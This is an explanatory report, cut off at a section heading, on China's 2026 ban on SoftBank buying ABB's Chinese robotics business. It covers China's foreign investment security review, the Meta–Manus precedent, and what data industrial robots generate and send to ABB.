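# China's prohibition of SoftBank's purchase of ABB Robotics

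## The sale and its prohibition

In early November 2026 the Chinese government prohibited SoftBank Group, a Japanese investment company, from buying the Chinese robotics business of ABB, a Swiss maker of electrical and automation equipment. SoftBank had agreed thirteen months earlier to buy ABB's entire global robotics division for $5.375 billion, and the prohibition has put the whole sale in doubt. Both companies said after the ban that they were still discussing the transaction. Neither had explained what the order meant for the global sale or announced a new timetable, according to EconoTimes' *China Blocks SoftBank’s Acquisition of ABB Robotics Business in China* (2026).

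The Office of the Working Mechanism for Foreign Investment Security Review (the review office) issued the order. It sits within the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's state planning agency, and can prohibit foreign investments that may affect national security. No official statement of its reasons has come to light. According to press reports based on unnamed people who spoke to the *Financial Times*, the reason was that data from robots could leave China and be used to train AI models, including those of OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT. SoftBank is a major investor in OpenAI.

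### The two companies

ABB Robotics mainly makes industrial, service and transport robots, some of them with AI functions, according to heise's *Softbank buys robotics company ABB Robotics for around 5.4 billion dollars*. Its best-known products are jointed arms that weld, lift and assemble parts in factories. Bloomberg's *SoftBank to Buy ABB’s Robotics Arm in $5.4 Billion Deal* (2025) lists the carmaker BMW as a customer. Linklaters (2026), the law firm that advised the banks financing the purchase, ranked the division second in the world among industrial robot makers, with more than 430,000 machines installed in 44 countries. Robotics is a fairly small part of ABB's business. When ABB announced the sale, it said the division employed about 7,000 of the group's roughly 110,000 people and had 2024 revenue of $2.3 billion, about 7 percent of the group's total.

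China is the division's largest market. AiSeek's *China blocks SoftBank’s $5.4 billion bid for ABB robotics business* (2026), an automated digest of press reports, puts the country at around 30 percent of the robotics business. If that share refers to revenue, it is worth a little under $700 million a year at the 2024 level. ABB has also run a $150 million robot factory in Shanghai since 2022, and it makes more than 90 percent of the robots it supplies to Chinese customers locally, according to *China blockiert ABB-Deal mit Softbank* (2026), a report by the Swiss agency Keystone-SDA in Inside IT. A buyer who had to leave China out would therefore lose a manufacturing operation as well as the division's biggest group of customers.

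SoftBank is mainly an investor, and its interest in robots follows from its interest in AI. In *Acquisition of ABB Ltd's Robotics Business* (2025), SoftBank said its mission was to bring about "artificial super intelligence" and named four areas of investment that serve it: AI chips, AI robots, AI data centres and energy. Masayoshi Son, its chairman and chief executive, said of the purchase, "SoftBank's next frontier is Physical AI." Physical AI means AI that perceives and acts in the physical world through robots or other machines.

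SoftBank already held stakes in several robotics companies. It listed its subsidiary SoftBank Robotics, the warehouse automation firms Berkshire Grey and AutoStore, the German robot maker Agile Robots, and Skild AI, an American company that develops general-purpose AI models for controlling robots. SoftBank had also taken a majority stake in the French company Aldebaran in 2012, and two years later the two launched a humanoid robot, Pepper, which The American Bazaar described as a failure. None of these holdings gave SoftBank a worldwide sales network or a base of factory customers comparable to ABB's.

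SoftBank's ties to OpenAI go beyond owning shares. In January 2025 it announced that it, OpenAI and the software company Oracle would jointly invest up to $500 billion in American AI infrastructure over four years, according to Adnkronos' *SoftBank to Acquire ABB’s Robotics Biz for 5.4 B. Dlrs* (2025). Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulatory decisions, records that the European Commission approved a joint venture between SoftBank and OpenAI on 4 May 2026. But SoftBank did not mention OpenAI when it announced the ABB purchase. It named the robotics companies above as having technology that would complement ABB's, and referred to its investments in generative AI only in general terms.

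### The agreement of October 2025

ABB first planned to spin off its robotics division. In April 2025 its chairman, Peter Voser, said that the division should start trading as a separately listed company during the second quarter of 2026, according to Control Design's *ABB Robotics shifts gears in acquisition by SoftBank* (2025). In a spin-off, the parent's shareholders usually receive shares in the new company, and the parent collects no purchase price. ABB justified the separation by saying that robotics had little in common with the rest of the group in technology or in how its markets behaved.

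The division's results had also been weak. Metalworking News' *SoftBank acquires ABB robotics unit for $5.375 billion* reported that ABB noted in April that orders and revenues had fallen sharply since 2023. The unaudited figures that ABB gave SoftBank also show declines, though the fall in revenue looks moderate. Revenue rose from $2,258 million in 2022 to $2,452 million in 2023, then fell 7 percent to $2,279 million in 2024. Operating profit, on ABB's own measure, fell by about a fifth in 2024, from $349 million to $277 million.

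SoftBank's board approved the purchase on 22 September 2025 and left the final terms to Son and the chief financial officer, Yoshimitsu Goto. The companies signed on 8 October at a price of $5.375 billion, about 2.4 times the division's 2024 revenue and 19 times its operating profit. ABB describes this figure as enterprise value, meaning the value of the business before accounting for its debts and cash. SoftBank calls it the total purchase price, subject to the usual adjustments for debt and working capital at closing. ABB expected a book gain of about $2.4 billion and, after transaction costs, about $5.3 billion in cash. Voser said the board had weighed the offer against the spin-off and that the sale would "create immediate value to ABB shareholders."

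The agreement is for a carve-out, the separation of part of a business so that it can have a different owner. ABB agreed to move its robotics business into a new holding company in Zürich, under the division's president, Marc Segura, and SoftBank agreed to buy all of that company's shares through a subsidiary. ABB is keeping Machine Automation, the other half of its "Robotics & Discrete Automation" business area, and has assigned it to its process automation business. Some trade coverage incorrectly reported that SoftBank was buying the whole area.

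ABB estimated that separating its robotics business would cost about $200 million, plus $400 million to $500 million in taxes connected with what it called "the local business carve-out". The word "local" suggests that ABB has to detach the business country by country before combining the pieces under the holding company. If so, the Chinese business is a separate part of the transaction, and an authority in Beijing can forbid its transfer without ruling on the shares of a company in Zürich.

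By the autumn of 2026 both sides had made plans that assumed the sale would close. Linklaters announced in August that it had advised on a loan of $1.75 billion for the purchase, about a third of the price. Inside IT reported that ABB had recently announced it would buy Rotork, a British automation company, for $5.5 billion, and that ABB's chief executive, Morten Wierod, had pointed to the expected income from the robotics sale when he presented that deal. If the sale failed, ABB would have to look for that money elsewhere and would still own a division it has twice arranged to give up.

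### Approvals outside China

SoftBank made the purchase conditional on regulatory approvals "including in the European Union, China, and the United States", and both companies expected to close in mid-to-late 2026. SoftBank did not name the authorities or the kinds of review. This matters because a country can examine a large cross-border sale both under merger control, for harm to competition, and in a security review, for danger to the state from foreign ownership. A deal that raises no competition problem can still fail a security review.

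The European Commission cleared the sale under EU merger control. Mayer Brown's *Europe Daily News, 31 March 2026* (2026), a law firm's digest of official EU business, lists the decision as "Non-opposition to a notified concentration (Case M.12248 - SBG / ABB Robotics)", where SBG is SoftBank Group. Non-opposition means that the Commission let the merger go ahead after the first stage of its examination. The entry does not date the decision, which must have been made on or before 31 March. AiSeek adds that the Commission attached no conditions. The Commission was judging competition, so its approval has little bearing on a dispute about data or national security.

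The Chinese order may not be the only obstacle to the sale, because the United States may not have approved it either. AiSeek reported that American approval was still outstanding in late October, which fits ABB's remark after the Chinese ban that the transaction still needed regulatory clearances. No American agency's own record of the case has surfaced, but this is weak evidence either way because the authorities there conduct merger and security reviews largely in confidence.

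### The first week of November

SoftBank said it received notice of the prohibition on 4 November. ABB confirmed the decision on 5 November, and *China bloquea la compra por 4.782 millones de la división de robótica* (Europa Press, 2026) reported that morning that the Chinese authorities had forbidden the acquisition of ABB's robotics business in China. ABB also confirmed the block to *The Robot Report*, whose article *Chinese regulators block SoftBank's $5.4B acquisition of ABB Robotics* (Wessling, 2026) credited the *Financial Times* with breaking the story.

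According to Keystone-SDA's account of the *Financial Times* article, the decision surprised SoftBank, which had still been counting on approval the week before. This is consistent with a notice on 4 November, the only date SoftBank has confirmed, but no official Chinese account of the sequence is available for comparison.

Some press reports said the NDRC had issued the ban and others named the review office, but these accounts are consistent because the office is part of the NDRC. Reports of the ban's extent differed more seriously. ABB said the ban applied to buying the business in China. EconoTimes' *China Bars SoftBank's Acquisition of ABB Robotics Business in China* (2026) noted the same day that the *Financial Times*, citing people familiar with the matter, had reported that the authorities planned to block the full $5.375 billion sale. ABB's version deserves more weight because ABB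 is a party to the deal and made its statement publicly under its own name. The other version may still describe the practical effect if SoftBank does not want the division without its largest market.

SoftBank's shares fell in Tokyo that Thursday, by about 5 percent in some reports and about 7 percent in others. AiSeek mentions a drop in shares of Arm, the chip designer SoftBank controls, and a wider sell-off in AI stocks, so SoftBank's fall is a poor measure of what investors thought the ban would cost.

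### Confirmed facts and anonymous accounts

The two companies have confirmed little. ABB has named the office that acted and said that the office prohibited the purchase of the Chinese business. The company also said that it and SoftBank remain in close contact and are working constructively on the transaction. ABB declined to say more when the Swiss news agency AWP asked how the ban would affect the whole sale and what would happen next. SoftBank has given the date of the notice, and Radar Digital's *China blocks SoftBank's acquisition of ABB Robotics* (2026) reported that SoftBank had confirmed the veto. Neither company gave a reason for the ban in these statements.

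Everything reported about China's motive comes from unnamed people, and most of it reached the public through the *Financial Times*. According to Keystone-SDA's summary of the newspaper's article, the Chinese authorities feared that robotics data could go abroad and help train AI models, possibly including OpenAI's. They were also reportedly examining whether intellectual property had to stay in China and considering whether parts of the business should pass to Chinese owners. Only the data concern reached the headlines. SoftBank was looking into whether it could make a fresh attempt. الاقتصادية's *"سوفت بنك" و"ABB" تدرسان استبعاد الصين لإنقاذ صفقة الروبوتات* (2026), an 8 November article in the Saudi business daily Al-Eqtisadiah, cites unnamed people familiar with the companies' later talks, who said that separating the Chinese business from the sale would be meant to allay the Chinese government's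 concerns.

Dozens of articles repeat the data concern, but they are not all independent confirmations of it. Keystone-SDA and *The Robot Report* both credit the *Financial Times*, so their coverage adds no second source. The attribution also tends to get lost as the story is repeated. Wessling's article credits the newspaper in the text, but its one-line summary for search engines gives the data concern as the reason for the ban, without attribution. The account may still be correct, and the newspaper's reporters may well have spoken to people who knew the case. But readers cannot tell whether those people worked for the Chinese authorities, one of the companies or an adviser, each of which would have had a different view of the review and a different interest in how the public understood it.

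An official Chinese text would settle some of this, and the NDRC sometimes publishes one. On 27 April 2026 it announced that its review office had blocked a foreign purchase of Manus and ordered the parties to unwind the transaction. Manus, a developer of AI agents, had said in December 2025 that it was joining the American company Meta. According to EconoTimes, the NDRC did not identify the buyer or give a reason in that notice. No such notice about ABB Robotics has been found from the NDRC or any other Chinese ministry.

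## How China's foreign investment security review works

The review office's power comes from two short texts, the Foreign Investment Law and the Measures for Security Review of Foreign Investments (the Measures). China's legislature passed the law in March 2019, and it took effect on 1 January 2020. Article 35 creates a review for any foreign investment "affecting or having the possibility to affect national security" and makes the outcome final, according to Shenzhen Government Online's English version, *Foreign Investment Law of the People's Republic of China* (2019). The Measures set out the procedure. The NDRC and the Ministry of Commerce, which jointly lead the review office, issued them on 19 December 2020, and they took effect on 18 January 2021. The Ministry of Commerce's *外商投资安全审查办法* (2020) is the official Chinese text, and the law firm Baker McKenzie's *Measures for Security Review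 of Foreign Investments* (2020) is a full English translation.

Neither text defines national security. The Measures are also based on the National Security Law of 2015, which defines it broadly enough to include economic and social development as well as defence. In practice, the office decides case by case what counts as national security.

### Which investments the office can review

Article 2 of the Measures defines foreign investment as investment activity that foreign investors conduct "directly or indirectly" in China. This covers new projects or companies, acquisitions of shares or assets of enterprises in China, and investment "through other means". Because the definition includes indirect investment, the office can examine a deal in which neither the buyer nor the seller is a Chinese company, since someone who buys a foreign parent company also acquires whatever it owns in China.

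Foreign investors must file in advance for any investment in defence, whatever the size of the stake. This covers arms makers, their suppliers and sites near military facilities. In the civilian sectors listed in Article 4, investors must file in advance only if the investment bears on national security and gives them actual control of the company. The list covers important farm products, energy and resources, major equipment manufacturing, infrastructure, transport, cultural products, information technology and internet services, financial services, key technologies and "other important sectors".

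Industrial robots could fall under major equipment or key technologies, and the closing words would cover them anyway. The office has not disclosed which heading it applied to ABB. In *The Meta-Manus deal*, the Beijing lawyer Zhou (2026) writes that foreign buyers in robotics, AI and semiconductors should expect closer scrutiny from both China and the United States. China is still encouraging foreign investment in robotics. According to Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026), a new catalogue of encouraged foreign investments, in force since February 2026, follows a five-year plan whose priorities include humanoid robots. Investments listed in the catalogue are not exempt from security review.

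The definition of actual control is broad. A foreign investor has actual control of a company if it holds at least half the shares. An investor with less than half has it if its votes allow "major influence" over board or shareholder decisions, or if anything else about the deal allows such influence over the company's business decisions, staff, finances or technology. Zhou puts the share threshold at more than 50 percent, whereas Baker McKenzie has "not less than 50%". Baker McKenzie's version is better because 50%以上 normally includes 50 percent itself in Chinese legal drafting. The difference determines whether an evenly split joint venture meets the test on shares alone, but it doesn't affect the ABB sale, in which SoftBank was to acquire all of the voting rights.

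### From filing to decision

The foreign investor or the Chinese party to the deal may consult the office before filing. The filing consists of a declaration, the investment plan, an explanation of whether the investment will affect national security, and anything else the office requires. The parties therefore have to address the security question first, possibly without knowing the office's concerns. The case can then pass through three stages.

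| Stage | Time limit | Possible results |
|---|---|---|
| Decision whether to review | 15 working days from receipt of a complete filing | No review needed, or general review |
| General review | 30 working days | Approval, or special review |
| Special review | 60 working days, which the office can extend | Approval, approval with conditions, or prohibition |

The parties may not carry out the investment during any stage of the review. Under Articles 8 and 9, special review can begin only after a general review has found that the investment affects or may affect national security, and the office can prohibit an investment only after special review. If the office followed its own rules, SoftBank's purchase went through every stage. *First public blocking of foreign acquisition on economic security ground* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Withers, instead presents general and special review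 as alternatives.

The office can open a special review if an investment *may* affect national security, but it can prohibit the investment only if it concludes that the investment *does* affect national security. It can also approve the investment with conditions, if these would remove the effect and the investor accepts them in writing. The Measures provide that the office "may" (可以) approve on these terms, so an investor who offers workable conditions has no right to approval. After a conditional approval, the office checks compliance by asking for documents or inspecting the site.

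The three periods total 105 working days, or about five months. SoftBank received notice of the prohibition 56 weeks after signing, which is roughly 265 working days in China, or two and a half times the statutory total.

The office may still have met its deadlines. The review period starts only when the office has a complete filing, and no date for that has become public. It pauses while the parties prepare further documents the office requests, and it starts over if they change the investment plan. The office can also extend a special review in "special circumstances" if it notifies the parties in writing. The Measures do not define those circumstances or limit the length of the extension. Early June is 105 working days before 4 November 2026, so a complete filing around then would fit an uninterrupted review. A filing in the winter of 2025–26 would imply a pause, a restart or an extension.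 The carve-out may also have delayed the filing, since the companies could hardly describe the Chinese part of the sale before ABB had settled how to separate it.

If the office prohibits a purchase that has already been completed, the investor must dispose of the shares or assets by a deadline and restore the situation that existed before the deal. The office can order the same if an investor refuses a demand to file, obtains approval with false documents, or violates the conditions of an approval and refuses to correct the violation. The Measures do not provide for fines, but offenders receive a bad entry in the state's credit information system, which exposes them to joint penalties from other authorities. Withers writes that most foreign investors and their advisers had seen little benefit in filing before closing, because the worst the office could do was order them to undo the deal.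 Closing without filing was a reasonable risk while the office was not known to have reversed a large deal.

### Reasons, appeals and merger control

The office must inform the parties of its decisions in writing and list any conditions it attaches. The Measures do not require it to give reasons or publish its decisions. The notice SoftBank received may still contain an explanation, but SoftBank has not released it.

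Security review decisions also cannot be appealed. In ordinary disputes with Chinese authorities, Article 26 of the Foreign Investment Law allows a foreign-owned company or its investor to use a complaint procedure, ask for administrative review or sue, but Article 35 makes security review decisions final. Because Article 35 covers only decisions made "in accordance with the law", a lawyer might argue that an unlawful decision can be challenged, though a Chinese court is unlikely to accept this in a national security case. The decision is final only for the investment that the parties filed, and the Measures do not prohibit them from filing a different one.

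Merger control gives companies more protection than the security review. Article 33 of the Foreign Investment Law requires foreign buyers to go through it separately under the Anti-Monopoly Law, and a different body, the State Administration for Market Regulation, examines the deal. The duty to notify that body depends on the parties' sales, so two foreign companies with no factories in China can need its approval if they sell enough there. If it prohibits a merger, it must give reasons and publish the decision, and the companies can ask for administrative review and then go to court.

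Those protections are of little use to a company that never receives a decision. In 2016 the American chip designer Qualcomm agreed to buy NXP, a Dutch chipmaker, at a price that eventually reached about $44 billion. By the summer of 2018, every authority whose approval the companies needed had cleared the purchase except China's merger authority. It had still not decided when the companies' own deadline passed on 25 July, during a trade dispute between China and the United States. Qualcomm gave up and paid NXP a $2 billion termination fee. Chinese officials denied any link with the trade dispute, and without a prohibition there was no reasoning for anyone to test. SoftBank did receive a formal decision, though it came from a different body and addressed a different question.

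Commentators sometimes confuse security review with antitrust review. In 2009 the Ministry of Commerce blocked Coca-Cola's bid for the Chinese juice maker Huiyuan under the Anti-Monopoly Law and published its reasons, which concerned competition. Zhou nevertheless lists the bid among the earlier cases under China's foreign investment review framework.

### The Manus case

The review office disclosed no prohibitions for more than five years. According to Dechert, the first disclosed prohibition was the April 2026 decision on Manus, a general-purpose AI agent that can carry out tasks such as coding an app or preparing a budget. The Manus decision is the nearest thing to a precedent for the ABB decision.

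Manus began as a company that its main founder set up in Beijing in April 2022, according to Zhong Lun's *Steering the Ship*, a Chinese law firm's account that disguises the names. In 2023 the founders put a foreign ownership structure on top: a Hong Kong company, which owned a second Beijing company that did the research and development, and a Singapore company for business abroad. Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots* explains that the Singapore company, Butterfly Effect Pte. Ltd., appeared publicly as the seller when Meta bought Manus.

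In the spring of 2025 the Californian venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment that valued Manus at about $500 million. Withers recounts that critics objected to American money funding a Chinese competitor, and that Manus soon cut its Chinese offices and moved its headquarters and senior researchers to Singapore. It reportedly also deleted its Chinese social media accounts and blocked Chinese visitors from its website. Lawyers call this kind of relocation "Singapore washing". By the end of the year Manus was nominally a Singaporean company.

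Meta's purchase of Manus followed on 29 December 2025. Withers and Zhong Lun put the price at about $2 billion, and Zhou at more than $2 billion. Meta promised that no Chinese ownership would remain and that Manus would stop operating in China. On 8 January 2026 the Ministry of Commerce announced that it would assess the deal. China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026) reports that the ministry said it would check the deal against rules on export controls, technology imports and exports, and outbound investment. The ministry did not list foreign investment security review, the power China eventually used.

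The decision came on 27 April 2026. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported in *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026) that the office had decided to "prohibit foreign investment in the Manus acquisition project" and had ordered the parties to revoke the deal. The official announcement was one sentence long and did not name Meta. Meta replied that the transaction had "complied fully with applicable law", according to Chan, Leung and Chan's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026). *The prohibition of the Manus acquisition*, a commentary by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account of China's state broadcaster, named Meta and argued that the decision was not a ban on AI companies going abroad.

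English-language reports disagree about whether Meta's purchase of Manus was already complete. Zhou calls it a "proposed" acquisition, and Crellin (2026), in *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*, quotes the statement as telling the parties to "withdraw" it. But the sale had closed in December and Meta had already integrated the business, according to O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026). On the day of the ban, Manus's website described the company as part of Meta. The office was therefore undoing a sale that had closed four months earlier.

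Lawyers have had to infer why a review of investment in China applied to the sale of a company in Singapore. The law firm Zhong Lun argues that when Meta bought Manus's Singapore company, it indirectly acquired assets that still belonged to a Chinese enterprise. The firm reasons that Manus's algorithms, data, research team and operating experience came from a Chinese business, and that the founders moved them abroad without registering an outbound investment, obtaining a technology export licence or passing a data export assessment. It adds that the earlier move to a Singapore parent did not itself require a security review, because the person in control was still Chinese.

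Zhou explains the decision by "substance over form", meaning that Chinese regulators care less about where the holding company is than about where the technology, key people, data and business came from, and whether they are still closely connected with China. Dechert largely agrees and counts the way the intellectual property left China as one of several factors. Withers notes that commentators have also pointed out that nobody filed the Manus deal for review. This may help explain why the office intervened so late, but it cannot explain why the review applied, because the parties had to file only if the Measures already covered the deal.

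Zhong Lun's argument depends on missing approvals, so a company that obtained all of them before leaving would have a good defence. Under Zhou's argument, a company could have every permit and still be Chinese in substance. A simpler possible explanation is that Meta indirectly acquired enterprises in China in the ordinary sense. According to Zhong Lun, the Beijing companies still exist, and if they belonged to the group that Meta bought, the office needed no special theory. Dechert writes as though the office had carried out a substance-over-form analysis, but the public announcement contains no analysis, so each of these explanations is an inference.

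Meta and Manus complied with the order, though it took months and Meta had insisted that the purchase was lawful. In June, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026) reported that Meta had separated Manus from its data systems and told staff to wind down their use of it. The founders were looking for $1 billion to buy the company back, about half of what Meta had paid. In August, Manus told its users that it would become independent again. As part of the separation, it planned to delete data that some users had generated since 29 December, the day of Meta's purchase. China Daily reported that those users would lose access for about two days and could restore their own backups afterwards. The order therefore affected the servers of a company outside China.

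### How the ABB sale compares

Control of Manus was passing from Chinese founders to an American company, whereas control of ABB's Chinese robotics business would have passed from a Swiss owner to a Japanese one. The legal texts do not exempt such a sale on the ground that it brings no new foreign investment into China. The Measures cover any acquisition by a foreign investor of an enterprise in China, whoever the seller is, and under the Foreign Investment Law a company incorporated in China can be wholly foreign-owned. This is sensible, because a government may trust one foreign owner and not another.

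Jurisdiction is also much easier to establish for ABB than for Manus, which had moved its headquarters and senior researchers out of China. ABB makes robots at a factory in Shanghai and sells them to Chinese customers, so SoftBank's purchase of the Zürich holding company would have been an indirect acquisition of that business on any reading of Article 2. The office therefore did not have to decide where the technology came from.

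This may also explain why the two orders differ in scope. The office treated all of Manus, including the Singapore company, as something it could return to its previous owners. ABB describes the order against SoftBank as a prohibition on buying the business in China. Buying a global manufacturer's factories in other countries is hard to present as indirect investment in China, so an order against the entire sale would have needed a bolder legal theory than either Zhong Lun or Zhou offers for Manus.

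The timing was more favourable to SoftBank than to Meta because SoftBank had not yet completed its purchase, so nobody has to return shares, separate computer systems or delete customers' data. The Manus decision came faster, with less than 16 weeks between the ministry's announcement in January and the prohibition, well within 105 working days. The office can evidently act quickly when it wants to, although an inquiry into a completed sale may not be comparable to a review of a pending one.

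The NDRC announced the Manus decision itself, and Dechert regards the announcement as a deliberate signal to companies that were moving out of China. The office may have had no similar message to send about ABB, or it may have left disclosure to the two companies, which were listed and had to inform their shareholders anyway. Either way, the Manus announcement would not have helped SoftBank much in predicting the outcome of its own review, because it contained no reasoning that could be applied to robots.

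The definition is less clear for smaller stakes. A 20 percent stake in ABB's robotics business, for example, would have required SoftBank to file if it came with a veto over budgets or a say in technical decisions, because either could amount to major influence. A purely passive stake of that size would not bring control, and the office has express power to demand a filing only for investments that fall under the duty to file. In an arms factory, by contrast, even a 1 percent stake requires a filing. The passive stake in ABB's business might still be reviewed, because Article 2 subjects every foreign investment that may affect national security to review, whatever its size, and Article 15 allows any authority, company or member of the public to suggest a review.

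It is less clear whether the review covers a startup that left China completely, obtaining every export approval and closing its last Chinese subsidiary, before selling itself to an American buyer. By Zhong Lun's reasoning, the assets would no longer be Chinese, and there would be no investment in China to review. By Zhou's reasoning, the office might still claim the case if the founders, engineers and original data were Chinese. The Manus case does not settle the question, because Manus had reportedly skipped the approvals and its Beijing companies still existed.

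### Decisions without reasons

The usual complaint about this system is that investors have to guess what the office objects to. The Foreign Investment Law promises them a "stable, transparent, foreseeable and level-playing market environment", but they have only a sentence about Manus and the companies' statements about ABB to go on. Legal commentators differ on why the office prohibited the Manus deal. Zhou suggests technology exports, data, evasion of Chinese rules and rivalry with the United States as possible grounds. Zhong Lun concentrates on the AI race, and the commentators whom Withers cites add the failure to file. A buyer could address some of these concerns, for example by leaving data in China or by filing early, but no deal structure will help if the real objection is to American access to Chinese AI. Investors also cannot tell how often the office prohibits deals. Dechert calls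 Manus the first prohibition that the office disclosed, so there may have been earlier ones.

Defenders of the system reply that other countries do the same. Some trade experts already saw the Measures as a response to tighter limits on Chinese investment in the United States, Australia and parts of Europe, according to Caixin Global's *Five Things to Know About China's New National Security Review* (2021). Zhong Lun argues that the United States would have blocked a Chinese purchase of an American AI startup in the same way. Zhou finds China's system broadly comparable to the US one, run by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), because both are separate from merger control and give officials wide discretion to clear a deal, attach conditions or prohibit it.

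The comparison with CFIUS is partly right on secrecy. CFIUS keeps its cases confidential and does not publish its reasoning. When the president prohibits a deal, the published order usually contains little more than a standard statement that there is credible evidence of a threat, and American law bars courts from reviewing the president's findings. A practical argument for this secrecy is that a full explanation could reveal intelligence or show a hostile buyer how to disguise the next attempt.

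The American system gives companies and the public some information that the Chinese one does not. Presidential orders prohibiting deals are public and name the parties, and CFIUS publishes yearly figures on its cases. In 2014 a federal appeals court ruled for Ralls, a Chinese-owned company that the president had ordered to give up wind farm projects near a naval site in Oregon. The court held that the government must show such a company the unclassified evidence against it and let it respond. Chinese law gives SoftBank no equivalent right. The office can question the parties during a review, and SoftBank may have learned some of its concerns from those questions, but later foreign buyers of Chinese factories have no access to those conversations.

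## What data industrial robots produce and who controls it

The press accounts do not specify which data China was concerned about. *China blockiert ABB-Robotik-Deal mit SoftBank* (trend.at, 2026), for example, refers only to robotics data, which can mean anything from a motor's temperature to the plan of an entire factory. An outsider could learn very different things from different types of this data, and ABB receives only some of it.

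### The robot cell and its data

A robot cell is the part of a factory where one or more robots do a particular job, such as welding car seat frames. A robot's arm usually has six joints, each with an electric motor and a sensor, called an encoder, that measures the joint's angle. The controller, a cabinet near the arm, contains the computer that runs the robot's program and the electronics that power the motors. Many times a second, it compares each joint's measured angle with the intended one and adjusts the motor current to correct the difference. The welding torch, the clamps that hold the frame and any cameras or force sensors connect either to the controller or to a separate computer that coordinates the production line and signals when the next frame is in place.

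The most basic records are joint positions and speeds. ABB's *Transmitted XML messages* (2013), part of a manual for its IRC5 controller, lists the data that the controller can send to another computer. The data include the arm's actual and desired positions, both as joint angles and as coordinates in space, with time stamps. An engineer can use these to redraw the tool's path. In the welding cell, the path follows the seams, so it shows part of the frame's shape, and the time between repetitions shows how many frames the cell makes. The positions alone do not show what the tool was doing or what was in front of it.

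Motor currents and force readings also provide information about physical contact. A motor's current is roughly proportional to its torque, so an engineer can use it to estimate a part's weight or detect growing friction in a gearbox. A force sensor at the robot's wrist measures how hard the tool presses. A factory that knows the path a plug should take to its socket may still not know how much force will seat it without breaking it.

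Camera images can reveal the most at a glance, including unreleased products, serial numbers, defects, neighbouring machines and workers' faces. But many industrial robot arms have no camera, because clamps hold each part in the same place and the arm only has to repeat a fixed movement.

A robot program is a set of instructions that specifies the positions the arm must reach, their order, the speed of travel and the signals that start and stop the tool. ABB's robots use a programming language called RAPID. In advertising its backup service, ABB asks customers how many days or weeks they would need to reprogram and fine-tune a robot after losing its program. A competitor with a copy of the program would get the results of that work, but would still need similar tools and clamps to use them.

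Process settings, such as welding current or glue flow, may be worth more than the robot's movements, because manufacturers often find them by trial and error and a competitor cannot easily work them out from the finished product. These settings are sometimes stored outside the robot controller. A welding power supply, for example, often has its own control unit, and the robot may only select one of the settings stored there.

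Fault and maintenance records contain alarms, operating hours, temperatures and battery voltages. Mitsubishi Electric lists several of these for its robots in *DataAct3.2 for Connected Product MELFAseries*, a notice required by European law. Such records show little about the goods being made, but the operating hours of every robot in a plant would show how many shifts the plant runs and whether production is rising or falling.

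Engineers also make digital models of cells and production lines, often before the real ones exist. ABB's software for this is RobotStudio, which simulates the controller as well as the arm. The cloud version produces an "exact digital twin", according to RoboticsTomorrow's *ABB RobotStudio® takes to the cloud enabling real-time collaboration*, so the real robot should move as precisely as the simulated one. Such a model can include the shape of the product, the position of every machine and the robot programs. It would probably be the most useful single file for someone who wanted to copy the line.

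These distinctions also appear in contracts. In its data policy, the robot software company Wandelbots (2026) lists programs separately from product metrics, machine data and data from peripheral devices.

### How much data a cell produces

The following example is illustrative and does not describe a particular ABB robot. Suppose that a controller reads three signals for each of six joints (position, speed and motor current), represents each reading as a 4-byte number and takes 250 readings a second:

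6 joints × 3 signals × 4 bytes × 250 readings = 18,000 bytes, or 18 kB, a second

That is about 1.6 GB a day if the robot runs around the clock. Now add one colour camera that takes 30 uncompressed pictures a second, each 640 by 480 pixels with three bytes per pixel:

640 × 480 pixels × 3 bytes × 30 pictures = 27.6 MB a second

The camera produces about 2.4 TB a day, roughly 1,500 times as much as the joints. Mitsubishi Electric states in its notice that its robots can generate up to 22.5 MB a second, which would be 1.9 TB a day at a constant rate. A factory may store far less than the robot generates.

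Factories keep very little of this data. The control software uses each joint reading for only a few milliseconds before the next one replaces it. Vision software typically finds the part in the picture, passes on a few coordinates and discards the image, unless the factory keeps pictures as proof of quality. Most of the data is also repetitive. A robot with a one-minute cycle makes the same movement 1,440 times a day, so a maintenance engineer can usually learn enough from averages and a list of exceptions.

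Data volume explains why images stay in the factory, but not why motion records do. One uncompressed camera stream requires a constant upload of about 220 megabits a second. One robot's joint signals need only 0.14 megabits a second, which even an old mobile connection can carry. A thousand robots would produce about 1.6 TB of joint data a day, less than the one camera would. A robot maker could therefore collect complete motion records from thousands of customers' machines if it had a reason to and the customers agreed.

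### From the controller to ABB

The customer has first access to the data. ABB's controllers have a built-in interface, Robot Web Services, through which other software can read program data, according to API Evangelist, a directory of software interfaces. To connect factory data software, an engineer enters the controller's network address and then lists the values to read, according to Litmus' guide *ABB Robot Web Services*. The factory can keep those values in its own database, and this set-up sends nothing to ABB.

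ABB receives data regularly only from robots that customers have connected to its Connected Services. To connect one, the customer opens an ABB account, puts the robot online and copies a code from its handheld control unit to ABB's website. ABB's *Product manual Connected Services* (2019) describes a small computer in the controller cabinet, called a service box, that filters information from the robot and exchanges data with a remote server over the internet. The box can use the factory's internet connection or a mobile connection with a SIM card from ABB. With the mobile connection, the data need not cross the customer's network. Some robots have this function built into the controller. The customer can disable the account through which the box receives commands from the server, but doing so blocks the service.

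ABB offers five connected services:

- Condition monitoring tracks trends and alarms, and takes a snapshot of the system when an alarm occurs.
- Backup management copies the robot's program automatically, either to the cloud or to any other server.
- Remote access lets a specialist work on the controller from elsewhere, at the customer's request and under its supervision.
- Fleet assessment compares a customer's robots with all the robots connected to ABB.
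- Asset optimisation provides regular reports on performance.

ABB's David Quevedo told customers in Houston that the company's monitoring service "scans the controller and the arm" and runs diagnostics even when a robot is working fine, according to Control Global's *Choose the robot service offerings you need*. The service was free during the warranty period and then cost $250 per robot a year.

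Most of the data that reaches ABB this way seems to concern the condition of the machine. ABB says its experts analyse logs and alarms in its cloud to detect problems early. The main exception is program backups, which contain the customer's own work, but customers can keep these on their own servers. ABB's description of the five services does not mention camera images. According to ABB's *Data driven services*, ABB analyses each robot's motion cycle once rather than continuously, as part of a different product, condition-based maintenance.

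### How much data from China ABB holds

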